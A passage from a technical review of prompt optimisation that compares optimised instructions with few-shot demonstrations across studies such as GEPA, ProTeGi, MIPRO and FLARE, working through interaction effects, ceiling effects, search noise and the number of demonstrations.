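Even so, DSPy's *Optimizers*, a guide to choosing between these programs, favours instructions when evaluation data is scarce or unrepresentative, because demonstrations describe particular training questions while an instruction can capture a more general pattern. It calls this a useful default, "not a universal law". Wan and colleagues found the opposite when they gave ProTeGi only five or ten validation questions. The advice may hold for GEPA but not for ProTeGi, since GEPA has better feedback to work from.

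### Tests by other researchers

GEPA's gains have been uneven when other researchers have used it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two recent reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On 500 HotPotQA questions, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the one-line seed prompt because it had found nothing better.

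A difference in task setup helps explain the contrast with the 31-point gain on HotPotQA in the original study. Agrawal and colleagues' program had to search for the relevant articles, and GEPA's instruction explained how to do this. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, two of which contained the information it needed, so there was no searching to improve.

They also estimated how large a validation gain GEPA could show by luck. If a search tests k prompts that are really no better than the seed, the apparent gain of the best one is roughly

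(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation questions and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a prompt's score and the seed's. For DeepSeek on HotPotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and on the test questions it scored 0.8 points below the seed. On MATH-500, the formula gives 3.4 points for DeepSeek, and the actual validation gain was 6.0. Most of that gain survived on the test set. The formula is only a rough guide, since it treats the prompts as independent although each is a revision of another, but in these two cases it separated the real improvement from the spurious one.

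DeepSeek's gains on MATH-500 came mainly from giving complete answers in the format the scoring program expected, whereas Qwen solved more problems correctly even among those where it had finished an answer under both prompts. So instructions can still improve the results of recent reasoning models, sometimes by fixing little more than the format. Giummarra and colleagues did not test demonstrations, which might have fixed the format too.

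Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction*, did include them. They had two Qwen3 models judge whether the writer of a Reddit post was under stress, and which of 28 emotion labels applied to a comment. They compared GEPA with MIPROv2, TextGrad, the seed prompt, the seed prompt with up to eight demonstrations taken from the training data without search, and GEPA+merge, a version of GEPA that can combine instructions from two successful prompts. Accuracy here means getting the complete set of labels right. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against missed cases for each label and averages over the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

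| Task and model | Highest macro-F1 | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, Qwen3-8B | GEPA (67.8) | GEPA (63.5) |
| Stress, Qwen3-32B | GEPA+merge (71.8) | Unsearched demonstrations (68.5) |
| Emotions, Qwen3-8B | MIPROv2 (16.8) | MIPROv2 (23.7) |
| Emotions, Qwen3-32B | GEPA+merge (25.1) | GEPA (26.0) |

Each task had only 200 test items, so small leads mean little. But these results are very different from those of the original study, where GEPA won every comparison. On one measure, a few unoptimised demonstrations did better than every optimiser.

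Yi and colleagues also found that written instructions can contain errors that bootstrapped demonstrations largely avoid. In some earlier searches, Qwen3-8B had to write its own improved instructions, and some were false. One listed 28 numbered emotion labels and got only three of the numbers right. Another assigned "anger" to seven different numbers. Validation usually catches instructions this bad, but less obvious errors got through. GEPA kept one instruction to name a single primary emotion, although a comment can have several. Bootstrapping is less likely to teach the wrong labels, because it checks each final answer. GEPA needs a model that writes instructions well, which may be one reason DSPy recommends a stronger model for writing them than for answering the questions.

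In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write the instructions and a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to write Terraform code, which specifies the servers, databases and other resources a company wants from a cloud provider. A demonstration would be unlikely to convey some of the rules GEPA added, such as the requirement that passwords for one type of database user have between 16 and 128 characters. A correct solution with a 20-character password follows this rule but doesn't show what the limits are. GEPA could learn the rule because it reads error messages from failed attempts, while bootstrapping discards those attempts.

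The model solved 53.2% of 186 tasks with GEPA and 45.2% with demonstrations from SIMBA, which can also add rules. Jouini concludes that optimising instructions works better than optimising demonstrations for this kind of code, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the two methods started from different programs. GEPA's program could look up the cloud provider's documentation and already solved 45.7% of tasks before optimisation. SIMBA's program could not look anything up, and SIMBA ran with minimal settings. Its program still solved about as many tasks as GEPA's did before optimisation, and over three times as many as the same model with a plain prompt (14.0%), so it would be at least as reasonable to be impressed by the demonstrations.

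GEPA's optimised program also solved 35 tasks that SIMBA's did not, and SIMBA's solved 20 that GEPA's did not. A program that could solve everything either one solved would reach 64%. This suggests that demonstrations had something to add, although some of the difference in which tasks were solved must come from the access to documentation. Jouini did not test a combined prompt, which might not keep the strengths of both.

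### Examples as material for writing instructions

An instruction optimiser may leave examples out of the final prompt, but it usually needs them to write a good instruction. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, measured how much these examples matter by varying what a model saw when it rewrote instructions. They ran a search similar to GEPA on five datasets, using Qwen3.5-9B both to answer the questions and to rewrite the instructions.

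| What the model saw when rewriting | Average test accuracy | Gain over the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Current instruction and task description only | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| The same, but each new instruction had to improve on three examples | 50.4 | 4.5 |
| A random mix of successes and failures | 49.6 | 3.7 |
| Failures only | 53.9 | 8.0 |

Rewording an instruction without seeing any examples achieved very little, much as Wan and colleagues' simple version of APE gained less than ProTeGi. The 8-point gain is less reliable than it looks, because most of it comes from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, the gain from failures averaged 1.5 points. Each version of the search ran only once per dataset, and scores vary by about a point even when the search returns the seed unchanged. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), also by Zhou and Cheng, a different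 way of organising the search beat GEPA on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, so GEPA's scores do not show the limit of what instructions can do.

Some optimisers give the writing model still more examples. In *FLARE*, Sundararaman, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that the shift away from demonstrations, which GEPA seemed to justify, is premature. FLARE shows the writing model a set of labelled reference examples, along with every validation question, its correct answer and the current prompt's answer. The model diagnoses the mistakes and rewrites the instruction. FLARE repeats this 40 times and keeps the prompt with the best validation score.

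Sundararaman and colleagues at Microsoft tested FLARE against GEPA on five tasks with both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Chat, and FLARE scored higher in all ten comparisons. The table shows five of them, with scores before and after optimisation.

| Task and model | FLARE | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels (GoEmotions), GPT-5.1 | 37.5 → 52.7 | 38.0 → 43.6 |
| Choosing and calling tools, GPT-5.1 | 78.0 → 87.0 | 74.0 → 76.0 |
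| HotPotQA, GPT-5-Chat | 38.0 → 52.2 | 38.0 → 42.2 |
| MedQA (medical questions), GPT-5.1 | 48.3 → 52.6 | 49.8 → 50.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (trivia), GPT-5.1 | 36.6 → 38.2 | 30.4 → 31.9 |

The last row should not count as a win for FLARE, because FLARE was already ahead before either method changed the prompt, and the two gained almost the same amount (1.6 points for FLARE and 1.5 for GEPA). The gains on emotion labels and HotPotQA are much more impressive. On emotion labels, GEPA with GPT-5.1 also did worse than OpenAI's own Prompt Optimizer, which scored 47.8 by rewriting the prompt to follow the company's recommended practices.

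Sundararaman and colleagues did not test FLARE without the reference examples, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from them. FLARE also uses every validation error, while GEPA uses a few training questions at a time, and FLARE made about 2.3 times as many model calls as GEPA in its best emotion-labelling run.

The result is not a clear victory for instructions either. FLARE's final prompt for emotion labels contains long rules about when to choose "neutral" or "curiosity", but it also has a section of cases to "memorize", with actual comments and their labels, such as "BLOCK BLOCK BLOCK him!", labelled neutral. These cases are effectively demonstrations. They may also explain why the writing model found no remaining errors on the validation set halfway through a run whose test score was only 52.7, since some of the validation answers could be looked up in the prompt.

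GEPA's instructions can also fill up with material from particular tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to optimise the system prompt of a command-line agent. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of the new text was lessons about named tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and step-by-step fixes. A full demonstration for an agent might be a record of dozens of commands, and a note on how to fix one problem conveys the same experience in far less text. But a prompt like this is a poor test of whether general instructions can replace examples.

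### Demonstrations and reasoning models

A different argument for leaving demonstrations out applies to reasoning models. These models reason without being shown how, so worked examples add less and may draw them away from a better approach of their own. Reasoning also seems to help models use instructions, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' number-guessing test.

The best-known evidence that demonstrations do harm comes from *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). Medprompt is a prompting strategy that had produced strong results with GPT-4 on medical questions. Without such prompting, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better than the GPT-4 models, and adding demonstrations lowered its scores. The researchers suggest that learning from examples in the prompt "may no longer be an effective steering approach" for reasoning models. They also report that o1-preview was close to the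 maximum on many of the medical benchmarks, which left demonstrations much more room to lower its scores than to raise them.

DeepSeek-R1 soon acquired a similar reputation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained the model first on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to give R1 clear instructions or a structured template rather than demonstrations, which it says lower the model's performance on complex tasks.

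Measurements on R1 are more mixed than this advice suggests. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of real-world situations, the May 2025 version of R1 fell from 100% accuracy to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included demonstrations. But a model that starts at 100% can't improve, and some models without special training in reasoning fell much further, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. Demonstrations can evidently hurt non-reasoning models too. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse with demonstrations on both news and legal text, although most of the other models improved.

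Demonstrations have also helped R1 a great deal. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no demonstrations to 91.3% with 30, a reduction of more than 60% in errors. This is probably because a model can't work out by reasoning alone exactly where the labellers drew the line between two neighbouring levels. Demonstrations show where that line is, while an instruction could explain it only if its writer had worked it out.

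This suggests that the kind of task matters at least as much as the kind of model. The effect of demonstrations also varied by task in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages. Three demonstrations made results notably worse on mathematics and science but better for most models on question answering and summarisation. The mathematics and science demonstrations contained answers without working, and the researchers suspect that models copied this format and skipped the reasoning they would otherwise have done. If so, the problem was the choice of demonstrations, and examples with full working might have avoided it.

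Even demonstrations that show their working can set a bad example by being too short. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher on MATH-500 when the worked solutions in the prompt were longer. On harder problems, it found that demonstrations could limit how long a model reasoned, so it left them out and let the model decide how long to reason. Without demonstrations, however, the base versions of GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse than the other models. These are all base models, but the effect on length is a plausible explanation for what happened to o1-preview. A demonstration that a person would consider thorough may be far shorter than the reasoning such a model would produce by itself.

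The advice against demonstrations therefore rests on old models and a few kinds of task. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series. More recently, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested how well models keep track of positions on a graph whose points are labelled with the names of fruit. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all did substantially better with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them.

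That experiment deliberately kept the models from reasoning at length by turning reasoning off, or setting it to "low" for Gemini, and limiting each response to 16 tokens. It shows that current models can still learn a great deal from demonstrations, but it tested them under the conditions in which demonstrations should help most. A fairer test of the advice would give a current model its full reasoning budget and compare three prompts: a GEPA instruction alone, the instruction with short worked examples, and the instruction with examples as long as the model's own reasoning.

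## Whether the gains add when both are used

GEPA's results leave the joint cell of the two-by-two grid empty, and most published comparisons leave at least one cell empty. Wan and colleagues filled all four for several models, so their tables are the best place to check whether the gains add. They don't report the interaction, but a few subtractions give it. For PaLM 2 on BIG-Bench Hard, with ProTeGi rewriting the instruction and mutation choosing the demonstrations, the calculation is:

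| Quantity | Arithmetic | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the instruction alone | 68.13 − 60.30 | 7.83 |
| Gain from the demonstrations alone | 72.92 − 60.30 | 12.62 |
| Sum of the separate gains | 7.83 + 12.62 | 20.45 |
| Gain from both together | 77.29 − 60.30 | 16.99 |
| Interaction | 16.99 − 20.45 | −3.46 |

Combining optimised instructions with demonstrations improves performance by less than the sum of their separate gains. ProTeGi's instruction adds 7.8 points to a prompt without demonstrations but only 4.4 to a prompt with optimised demonstrations.

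### The other grids

The same calculation works for the other models and instruction optimisers. The demonstrations come from random search in the GPT-3.5 and MMLU rows and from mutation in the rest.

| Model and benchmark | Instruction optimiser | Neither | Instruction only | Demonstrations only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | ProTeGi | 60.30 | 68.13 | 72.92 | 77.29 | −3.46 |
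| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | APE | 60.30 | 64.96 | 72.92 | 76.25 | −1.33 |
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | OPRO | 60.30 | 63.04 | 72.92 | 73.06 | −2.60 |
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | PromptAgent | 60.30 | 65.66 | 72.92 | 72.77 | −5.51 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | ProTeGi | 63.14 | 65.91 | 75.77 | 79.01 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | ProTeGi | 75.07 | 80.39 | 82.42 | 84.49 | −3.25 |
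| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | APE | 75.07 | 77.52 | 82.42 | 84.76 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | ProTeGi | 58.99 | 68.90 | 76.79 | 80.17 | −6.53 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | APE | 58.99 | 62.98 | 76.79 | 78.44 | −2.34 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | ProTeGi | 65.77 | 69.73 | 72.75 | 72.31 | −4.40 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MMLU | ProTeGi | 69.06 | 68.63 | 71.38 | 71.19 | +0.24 |

Using both methods gave the highest score in eight of the 11 rows, so they are usually complementary in the weak sense. The interaction is negative in nine rows, although these rows are not all independent evidence because rows for the same model share two of their four scores. The two positive values are weak evidence that the methods strengthen each other. Gemini 1.0 Pro's +0.47 on BIG-Bench Hard becomes −0.27 when random search replaces mutation. On MMLU, the instruction slightly lowered the same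 model's score both with and without demonstrations, so it produced no gain to add.

PaLM 2 on MMLU is the clearest case of substitution. The rewritten instruction raised the score by 4 points by itself but lowered it by 0.4 when combined with optimised demonstrations. On the "miscellaneous" subject, the instruction alone raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.0% and demonstrations alone raised it to 90.8%, while both together reached 88.8%. The seed prompt probably made the model answer in an unhelpful way, which either method corrected, since a rewritten instruction is unlikely to have taught PaLM 2 that much general knowledge.

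ProTeGi's gains overlapped with those from demonstrations more than APE's did. When the prompt also had optimised demonstrations, APE's instructions kept 71% of their value on PaLM 2, 96% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 41% on GPT-3.5, while ProTeGi's kept 56%, 39% and 34%. We would expect this if ProTeGi's instructions often contain copied examples, since APE only paraphrased the seed. But copied examples can't explain all of the overlap. On *hyperbaton*, an adjective-order task, ProTeGi copied four solved questions into its instruction and had an interaction of −33.5 points on PaLM 2, but APE's was still −25.5.

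### How much of the overlap a ceiling could explain

For PaLM 2, the interaction between the ProTeGi instruction and the mutation demonstrations is smaller on the log-odds scale but still negative. The instruction alone adds 0.342, the demonstrations alone add 0.573, and both together add 0.807, which is 0.108 less than the sum of the separate gains. The joint score would have been 80.75% if the gains had added in percentage points and 79.1% if they had added in log-odds, but it was 77.3%. By this calculation, the ceiling effect explains about 1.6 of the 3.5 points of overlap.

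That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats 26 tasks as one task with an accuracy of 60%. Although the average was 77%, some tasks were already at the ceiling, and on four of them the gains could not have added.

| Task | Neither | Instruction only | Demonstrations only | Score if the gains added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *web_of_lies* | 55.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 120.0 | 99.5 |
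| *hyperbaton* | 55.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 118.0 | 84.5 |
| *object_counting* | 69.5 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 113.0 | 99.0 |
| *temporal_sequences* | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 111.5 | 100.0 |

Replacing the impossible predictions with 100% changes the average interaction over all 26 tasks from −3.5 to −1.1. So the hard limit at 100% is enough to explain about two-thirds of the overlap, without any assumption about log-odds. (It doesn't explain *hyperbaton*, where the joint score was lower than the score with demonstrations alone.)

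Calculating log-odds separately for each task gives an even weaker result. The interaction for *web_of_lies* goes from −20.5 points to +1.33 in log-odds, because the rise from 93.5% to 99.5% eliminates most of the remaining errors. The average interaction is almost exactly zero over 25 tasks, excluding *temporal_sequences*, whose joint score of 100% has infinite log-odds. Counting that score as 199.5 correct answers out of 200 gives an average of −0.08 over all 26 tasks. Near 100%, a single question can change log-odds a great deal, so this does not show that the gains add. But it does make PaLM 2's results on BIG-Bench Hard poor evidence that instructions and demonstrations are substitutes.

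The evidence from GPT-3.5 is better, and much of the overlap there seems to be real. The interaction with ProTeGi was −6.5 points, and capping the predictions at 100% shrinks it by only 1.2 points. In log-odds, the interaction averages −0.24 across the 11 tasks and is negative on eight of them.

### Differences between tasks

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On PaLM 2 with ProTeGi and mutation, the interaction ranges from −33.5 points on *hyperbaton* to +26.0 on *multistep_arithmetic_two*, and it is negative on 18 of the 26 tasks. Some of these interactions would hold on any scale, because the optimised instruction helped without demonstrations and hurt with them on six tasks, and did the reverse on three. Most of the score changes behind these counts are small enough to be noise, but on *geometric_shapes*, one of the three, the instruction lowered the score by 7.5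 points without demonstrations and raised it by 10.5 with them.

The two largest positive interactions, on *multistep_arithmetic_two* and on the seven-object version of *tracking_shuffled_objects* (+23.0), may come more from how Wan and colleagues made the demonstrations than from how the instruction and demonstrations work together in the finished prompt. For the joint cell, the model wrote the demonstrations under the optimised instruction, and on these two tasks they are probably better than those in the demonstrations-only cell. A grid that used the same demonstrations in both cells might show more overlap between the gains.

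Their reversed-order test on 11 tasks, which kept the demonstrations fixed, comes closer to such a grid. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 78.47 on those tasks with neither method and 79.20 with APE's instruction alone. The interaction is therefore +1.3 in the usual order and +0.5 in the reversed order. Both values are small, but the instruction alone added only 0.73 points, which left little gain that could overlap with that from the demonstrations.

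The same experiment does not supply a usable grid for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper's instruction-only scores for that model are identical, on all 11 tasks, to those it reports elsewhere for GPT-3.5. This looks like a copying error, and an interaction calculated from those scores would be meaningless.

### Noise in the questions and in the search

For these particular prompts on these 26 kinds of task, the average interaction of −3.46 points has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so the overlap is unlikely to be a fluke. That standard error reflects only the choice of test questions, about 200 per task. To predict the interaction on other tasks, we also have to account for differences between tasks. The standard error is then about 2.5 points, and zero is well within the plausible range.

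Neither figure fully accounts for chance in the search. A program that samples instructions or sets of demonstrations can select different ones each time it runs, and Wan and colleagues report only one score for each combination of task and method. Their test with half the search budget shows how large the effect of chance could be. On the five-object version of *tracking_shuffled_objects*, mutation with the seed instruction scored 53% with the full budget and 32% with half of it. Using the lower score in the grid would change that task's interaction from +3 to +24. The smaller budget may explain part of the fall, but the average over all tasks fell by only 1.4 points.

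Studies that repeat their searches find modest to large variation in scores between runs. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) reports test scores of 86.57, 85.36 and 84.84 from three runs of random search over demonstrations on GSM8K, a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If all four cells of a grid varied that much, an interaction based on single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is larger than several of the values in the table above. *CAPO* (2025), which introduces an optimiser for both instructions and demonstrations, also ran its search without demonstrations. The resulting prompts averaged 59.2% on GSM8K with Llama-3.3-70B, with a spread of about 5 points between runs. A single run of that search would be nearly useless for estimating an interaction of 3 points.

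A significance test on the final prompt doesn't solve this problem. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was statistically significant for DeepSeek, but they point out that this result applies to the one prompt their search produced, not to GEPA's stability across runs. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) used a better design in its ablation experiments, repeating each search three times and evaluating every resulting prompt 20 times. This separates variation between searches from randomness in the model's answers, though it would take a lot of compute for a full grid.

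### What "greater than the sum of its parts" means

These mostly negative interactions don't contradict Wan and colleagues' phrase, because it refers to their fixed-budget experiment. Dividing a budget between searching for instructions and searching for demonstrations can work better than using it all on one, even when their gains overlap, because each search has diminishing returns. On PaLM 2, 16 evaluations of mutation, which searches for demonstrations, gave a score of 71.48 with the seed instruction. Another 16 on demonstrations raised it to 72.92, a gain of 1.4 points, while 16 on ProTeGi, which searches for instructions, raised it to 73.98, a gain of 2.5. After a fairly thorough search for demonstrations, the instruction therefore had more room for improvement. To test whether the gains add, we would also need to know what each half of the divided budget achieved without the other.

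Their discussion of the results is closer to the interaction calculated here. They write that the benefits "stack up but are largely attributable" to the demonstrations, and that the choice of instruction optimiser matters less once the demonstrations are good. In the PaLM 2 table, the gap between the best and worst instruction methods, including the seed instruction, narrows from 7.8 points without demonstrations to 4.5 with demonstrations found by mutation, as expected when gains are sub-additive.

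### MIPRO's grids

The seven-task study that introduced MIPRO also fills all four cells, which gives these interactions:

| Task | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|
| HotPotQA Conditional | +4.3 |
| ScoNe | +1.6 |
| HotPotQA | −0.1 |
| Iris | −1.0 |
| Heart Disease | −4.0 |
| HoVer | −6.0 |
| Iris with a misspelt prompt | −14.7 |

HotPotQA Conditional, the task with four rules about the form of the answer, was designed to show that instructions matter most, but its results don't clearly show that they are worth more when combined with demonstrations. The gains look super-additive in percentage points, but all four scores are below 25%. Near zero, equal gains in log-odds produce increasingly large gains in percentage points, the opposite of what happens near a ceiling. If the gains had added in log-odds, the joint score would have been 23.7, almost exactly the 23.3 that MIPRO achieved.

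The gains on the misspelt version of Iris are sub-additive on both scales, but this version may have its own ceiling. The seed prompt misspells one of three equally common species. A model that copied the misspelling would fail on about a third of the flowers however well it classified them, so its score would stop near 67%. The joint score was 68.7. A calculation that assumes accuracy can rise to 100% doesn't account for such a limit.

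### MIPROv2 with and without demonstrations

More recently, Agrawal and colleagues compared two versions of MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini, one that optimises only instructions and one that optimises both instructions and demonstrations.

| Task | Seed prompt | Instructions only | Both | Change with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.00 | 38.00 | 58.00 | +20.00 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 48.67 | 51.33 | +2.66 |
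| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.97 | 61.84 | +0.87 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 52.04 | 49.15 | −2.89 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 51.33 | 48.33 | −3.00 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 91.85 | 83.37 | −8.48 |

The average change of +1.5 points is misleading because it combines one very large gain with several losses. Without HotPotQA, adding demonstrations to the search lowered the average by 2.2 points. On HotPotQA, the instruction-only search gained nothing, while the joint search gained 20 points. On PUPA, the privacy task, the instruction-only search gained 13 points and the joint search gained barely a third of that. The two versions ran separate searches and may have ended with different instructions, so the last column does not isolate the effect of demonstrations.

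We can't calculate the interaction without a score for demonstrations alone, but the three known scores limit its possible values. On PUPA, the interaction is 83.37 − 91.85 + 78.57, or 70.09, minus the missing score. It is negative unless demonstrations alone would have lowered the seed prompt's score by more than 8 points, to below 70.09. On HotPotQA, the interaction is 58 minus the missing score, so it could be positive, zero or negative. If demonstrations alone would also have scored 58, the gains would add trivially, because the instruction would contribute nothing with or without demonstrations.

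### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Studies from the last two years that test every combination of the two are hard to find, because most compare whole optimisers, which doesn't require testing each combination. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tests demonstrations alone and joint optimisation but not optimised instructions alone. Sadjoli and colleagues test instructions alone and joint optimisation but not optimised demonstrations alone. They also use TextGrad for instructions alone and MIPRO for joint optimisation, so a difference between the two results could come from the search method.

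*Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) does not report a score for optimised instructions alone. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, Google's Gemma 2 27B averaged 50.5% without optimisation, 81.9% with demonstrations found by random search and 78.8% with MIPROv2's joint search over instructions and demonstrations. The joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains unless optimised instructions alone would have scored below 47.4%, which is worse than no optimisation. Demonstrations alone also beat the joint search by 3 points. When a few worked solutions help this much, searching over instructions as well may mainly give the optimiser more chances to choose a worse prompt.

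Some studies claim complementarity on less evidence. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) used MIPRO to expand a one-sentence instruction to about 40 sentences, then added ten examples with human-written reasoning. It calls the two complementary because the combination beat either one alone, which, as in the earlier cases, is complementarity in the weak sense. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) is more cautious about a similar step, in which retrieved demonstrations were added to prompts already optimised for stance detection (judging whether a text is for or against something). Across five models and four datasets, the demonstrations helped in several settings, particularly on posts about guns and vaccines, but elsewhere they helped little or lowered the score.

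*ESPO* (2026) reports four scores for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU that look like a complete grid but don't belong to one: 70.2% for the default prompt, 22.0% for COPRO (which optimises instructions), 22.0% for bootstrapped demonstrations and 69.2% for MIPROv2. Putting them into the formula gives a misleading interaction of +95 points. The default prompt is 522 characters long, while the prompts from COPRO and bootstrapping have 181 and 55 characters, so it is almost certainly not the weak prompt from which the optimisers started. The 22% scores are also below what guessing would score on a four-option test, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers.

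*Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) is the closest recent equivalent to a grid, though its prompt is for a router, a language model that reads a problem and picks one of several expert programs to solve it. The researchers varied whether the router also saw earlier cases and the experts' responses, and whether GEPA had optimised its instruction. Without GEPA, the extra context slightly lowered average accuracy over four settings. But GEPA's gain was largest when the router had all of that context, at 1.75 points on average. This suggests a positive interaction, perhaps because the optimised instruction told the router how to use the cases. The effects are small, though, and choosing an expert is unlike answering a question, so the result is a reason to run the experiment on ordinary tasks with current models, but only weak evidence of what it would find.

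## How the answer changes with the number of demonstrations

The grids from Wan and colleagues in the previous section all use three demonstrations, so they show the interaction at only one value of k. The competing views predict different changes as k rises. If demonstrations only identify the task, the instruction should add almost nothing after the first few, as in the Bayesian example, where five demonstrations cut its value from 30 points to 2. If the instruction states a rule that demonstrations rarely show, it should stay useful at much larger k.

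### A rule for one input in twenty

Suppose a rule applies to 5% of a task's inputs. The probability that k randomly drawn demonstrations include at least one such input is

1 − 0.95^k

The last two columns give the predicted gain in accuracy, in points, from stating the rule in the instruction. The prediction assumes that the model follows the rule only if the instruction states it or enough demonstrations show it, and that it answers all other questions correctly either way.

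| k | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least two | Value of the instruction if one case is enough | Value if the model needs two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 14% | 1% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The instruction loses its value only after dozens of demonstrations. The last column is probably more realistic, because a single case often fits several rules, as "1969 Peace!" did in HotPotQA Conditional.

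Average accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, because stating the rule can raise the average by at most 5 points, and a test set of 200 questions would contain only about ten cases where the rule applies. On those cases alone, stating the rule still raises accuracy by 36 points at k = 20, even if one example is enough to teach the rule.

Bootstrapping makes rule cases even rarer. If a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly but only 20% of the questions the rule covers, 1.3% of its correct outputs will illustrate the rule. Twenty bootstrapped demonstrations would have a 23% chance of including a rule case, rather than 64%.

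Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the Bayesian account in a way that covers both predictions. In simplified form, their bound on the error after k demonstrations is proportional to

exp(c − αk)

where c is the fixed cost of an instruction that points towards the wrong task, and α is the average evidence each demonstration gives against the closest rival task. If two tasks differ only in a rule for rare inputs, α is small. When one demonstration in twenty bears on the rule, the evidence builds up twenty times more slowly than it would if they all did.

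So k is only a rough measure of how much information the demonstrations give the model. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt like the capital-city one in the first section, where a pair such as Australia → Sydney would settle the rule. In their test on a task that matches countries with sports, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 20.2% with eight demonstrations that fitted several possible rules and 60.2% with eight that pointed clearly to one.

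### The best number differs between models

Most experiments on shot counts keep the instruction fixed and vary only the demonstrations. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on 200 news stories from AG News. The instruction listed the four topics and told the model to respond with only the category name. The table gives macro-F1, with each model's best score in bold.

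| Model | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | **0.922** | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | **0.897** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | **0.866** | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | **0.877** | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | **0.907** | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

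The best number of demonstrations ranges from 0 to 8. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are too small to be statistically significant with 200 stories, but the changes in the Llama models' scores are far larger than the sampling error from the choice of questions. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two, then recovered only part of the loss as more were added.

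Dwivedi and Soni think that a few demonstrations make this model deliberate about the examples, and that more of them bring back its short answers. A simpler possible explanation is that with fewer than four demonstrations, at least one of the four topics has no example, which may bias the model against that topic. Llama 3.3 70B did worst at exactly those values of k. But this can't explain all the results, since Gemini Flash Lite did best with two demonstrations, and with eight, Llama 4 Scout was still far below its starting score.

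The experiment also used only one set of demonstrations for each k, so its curves mix the effect of the number of demonstrations with the effect of which ones happened to be chosen. In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a study of extracting information from scanned forms, changing the demonstrations while keeping k at three changed the scores of both models tested, even when the same strategy had selected each set.

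### How much of the swing comes from reading the answers

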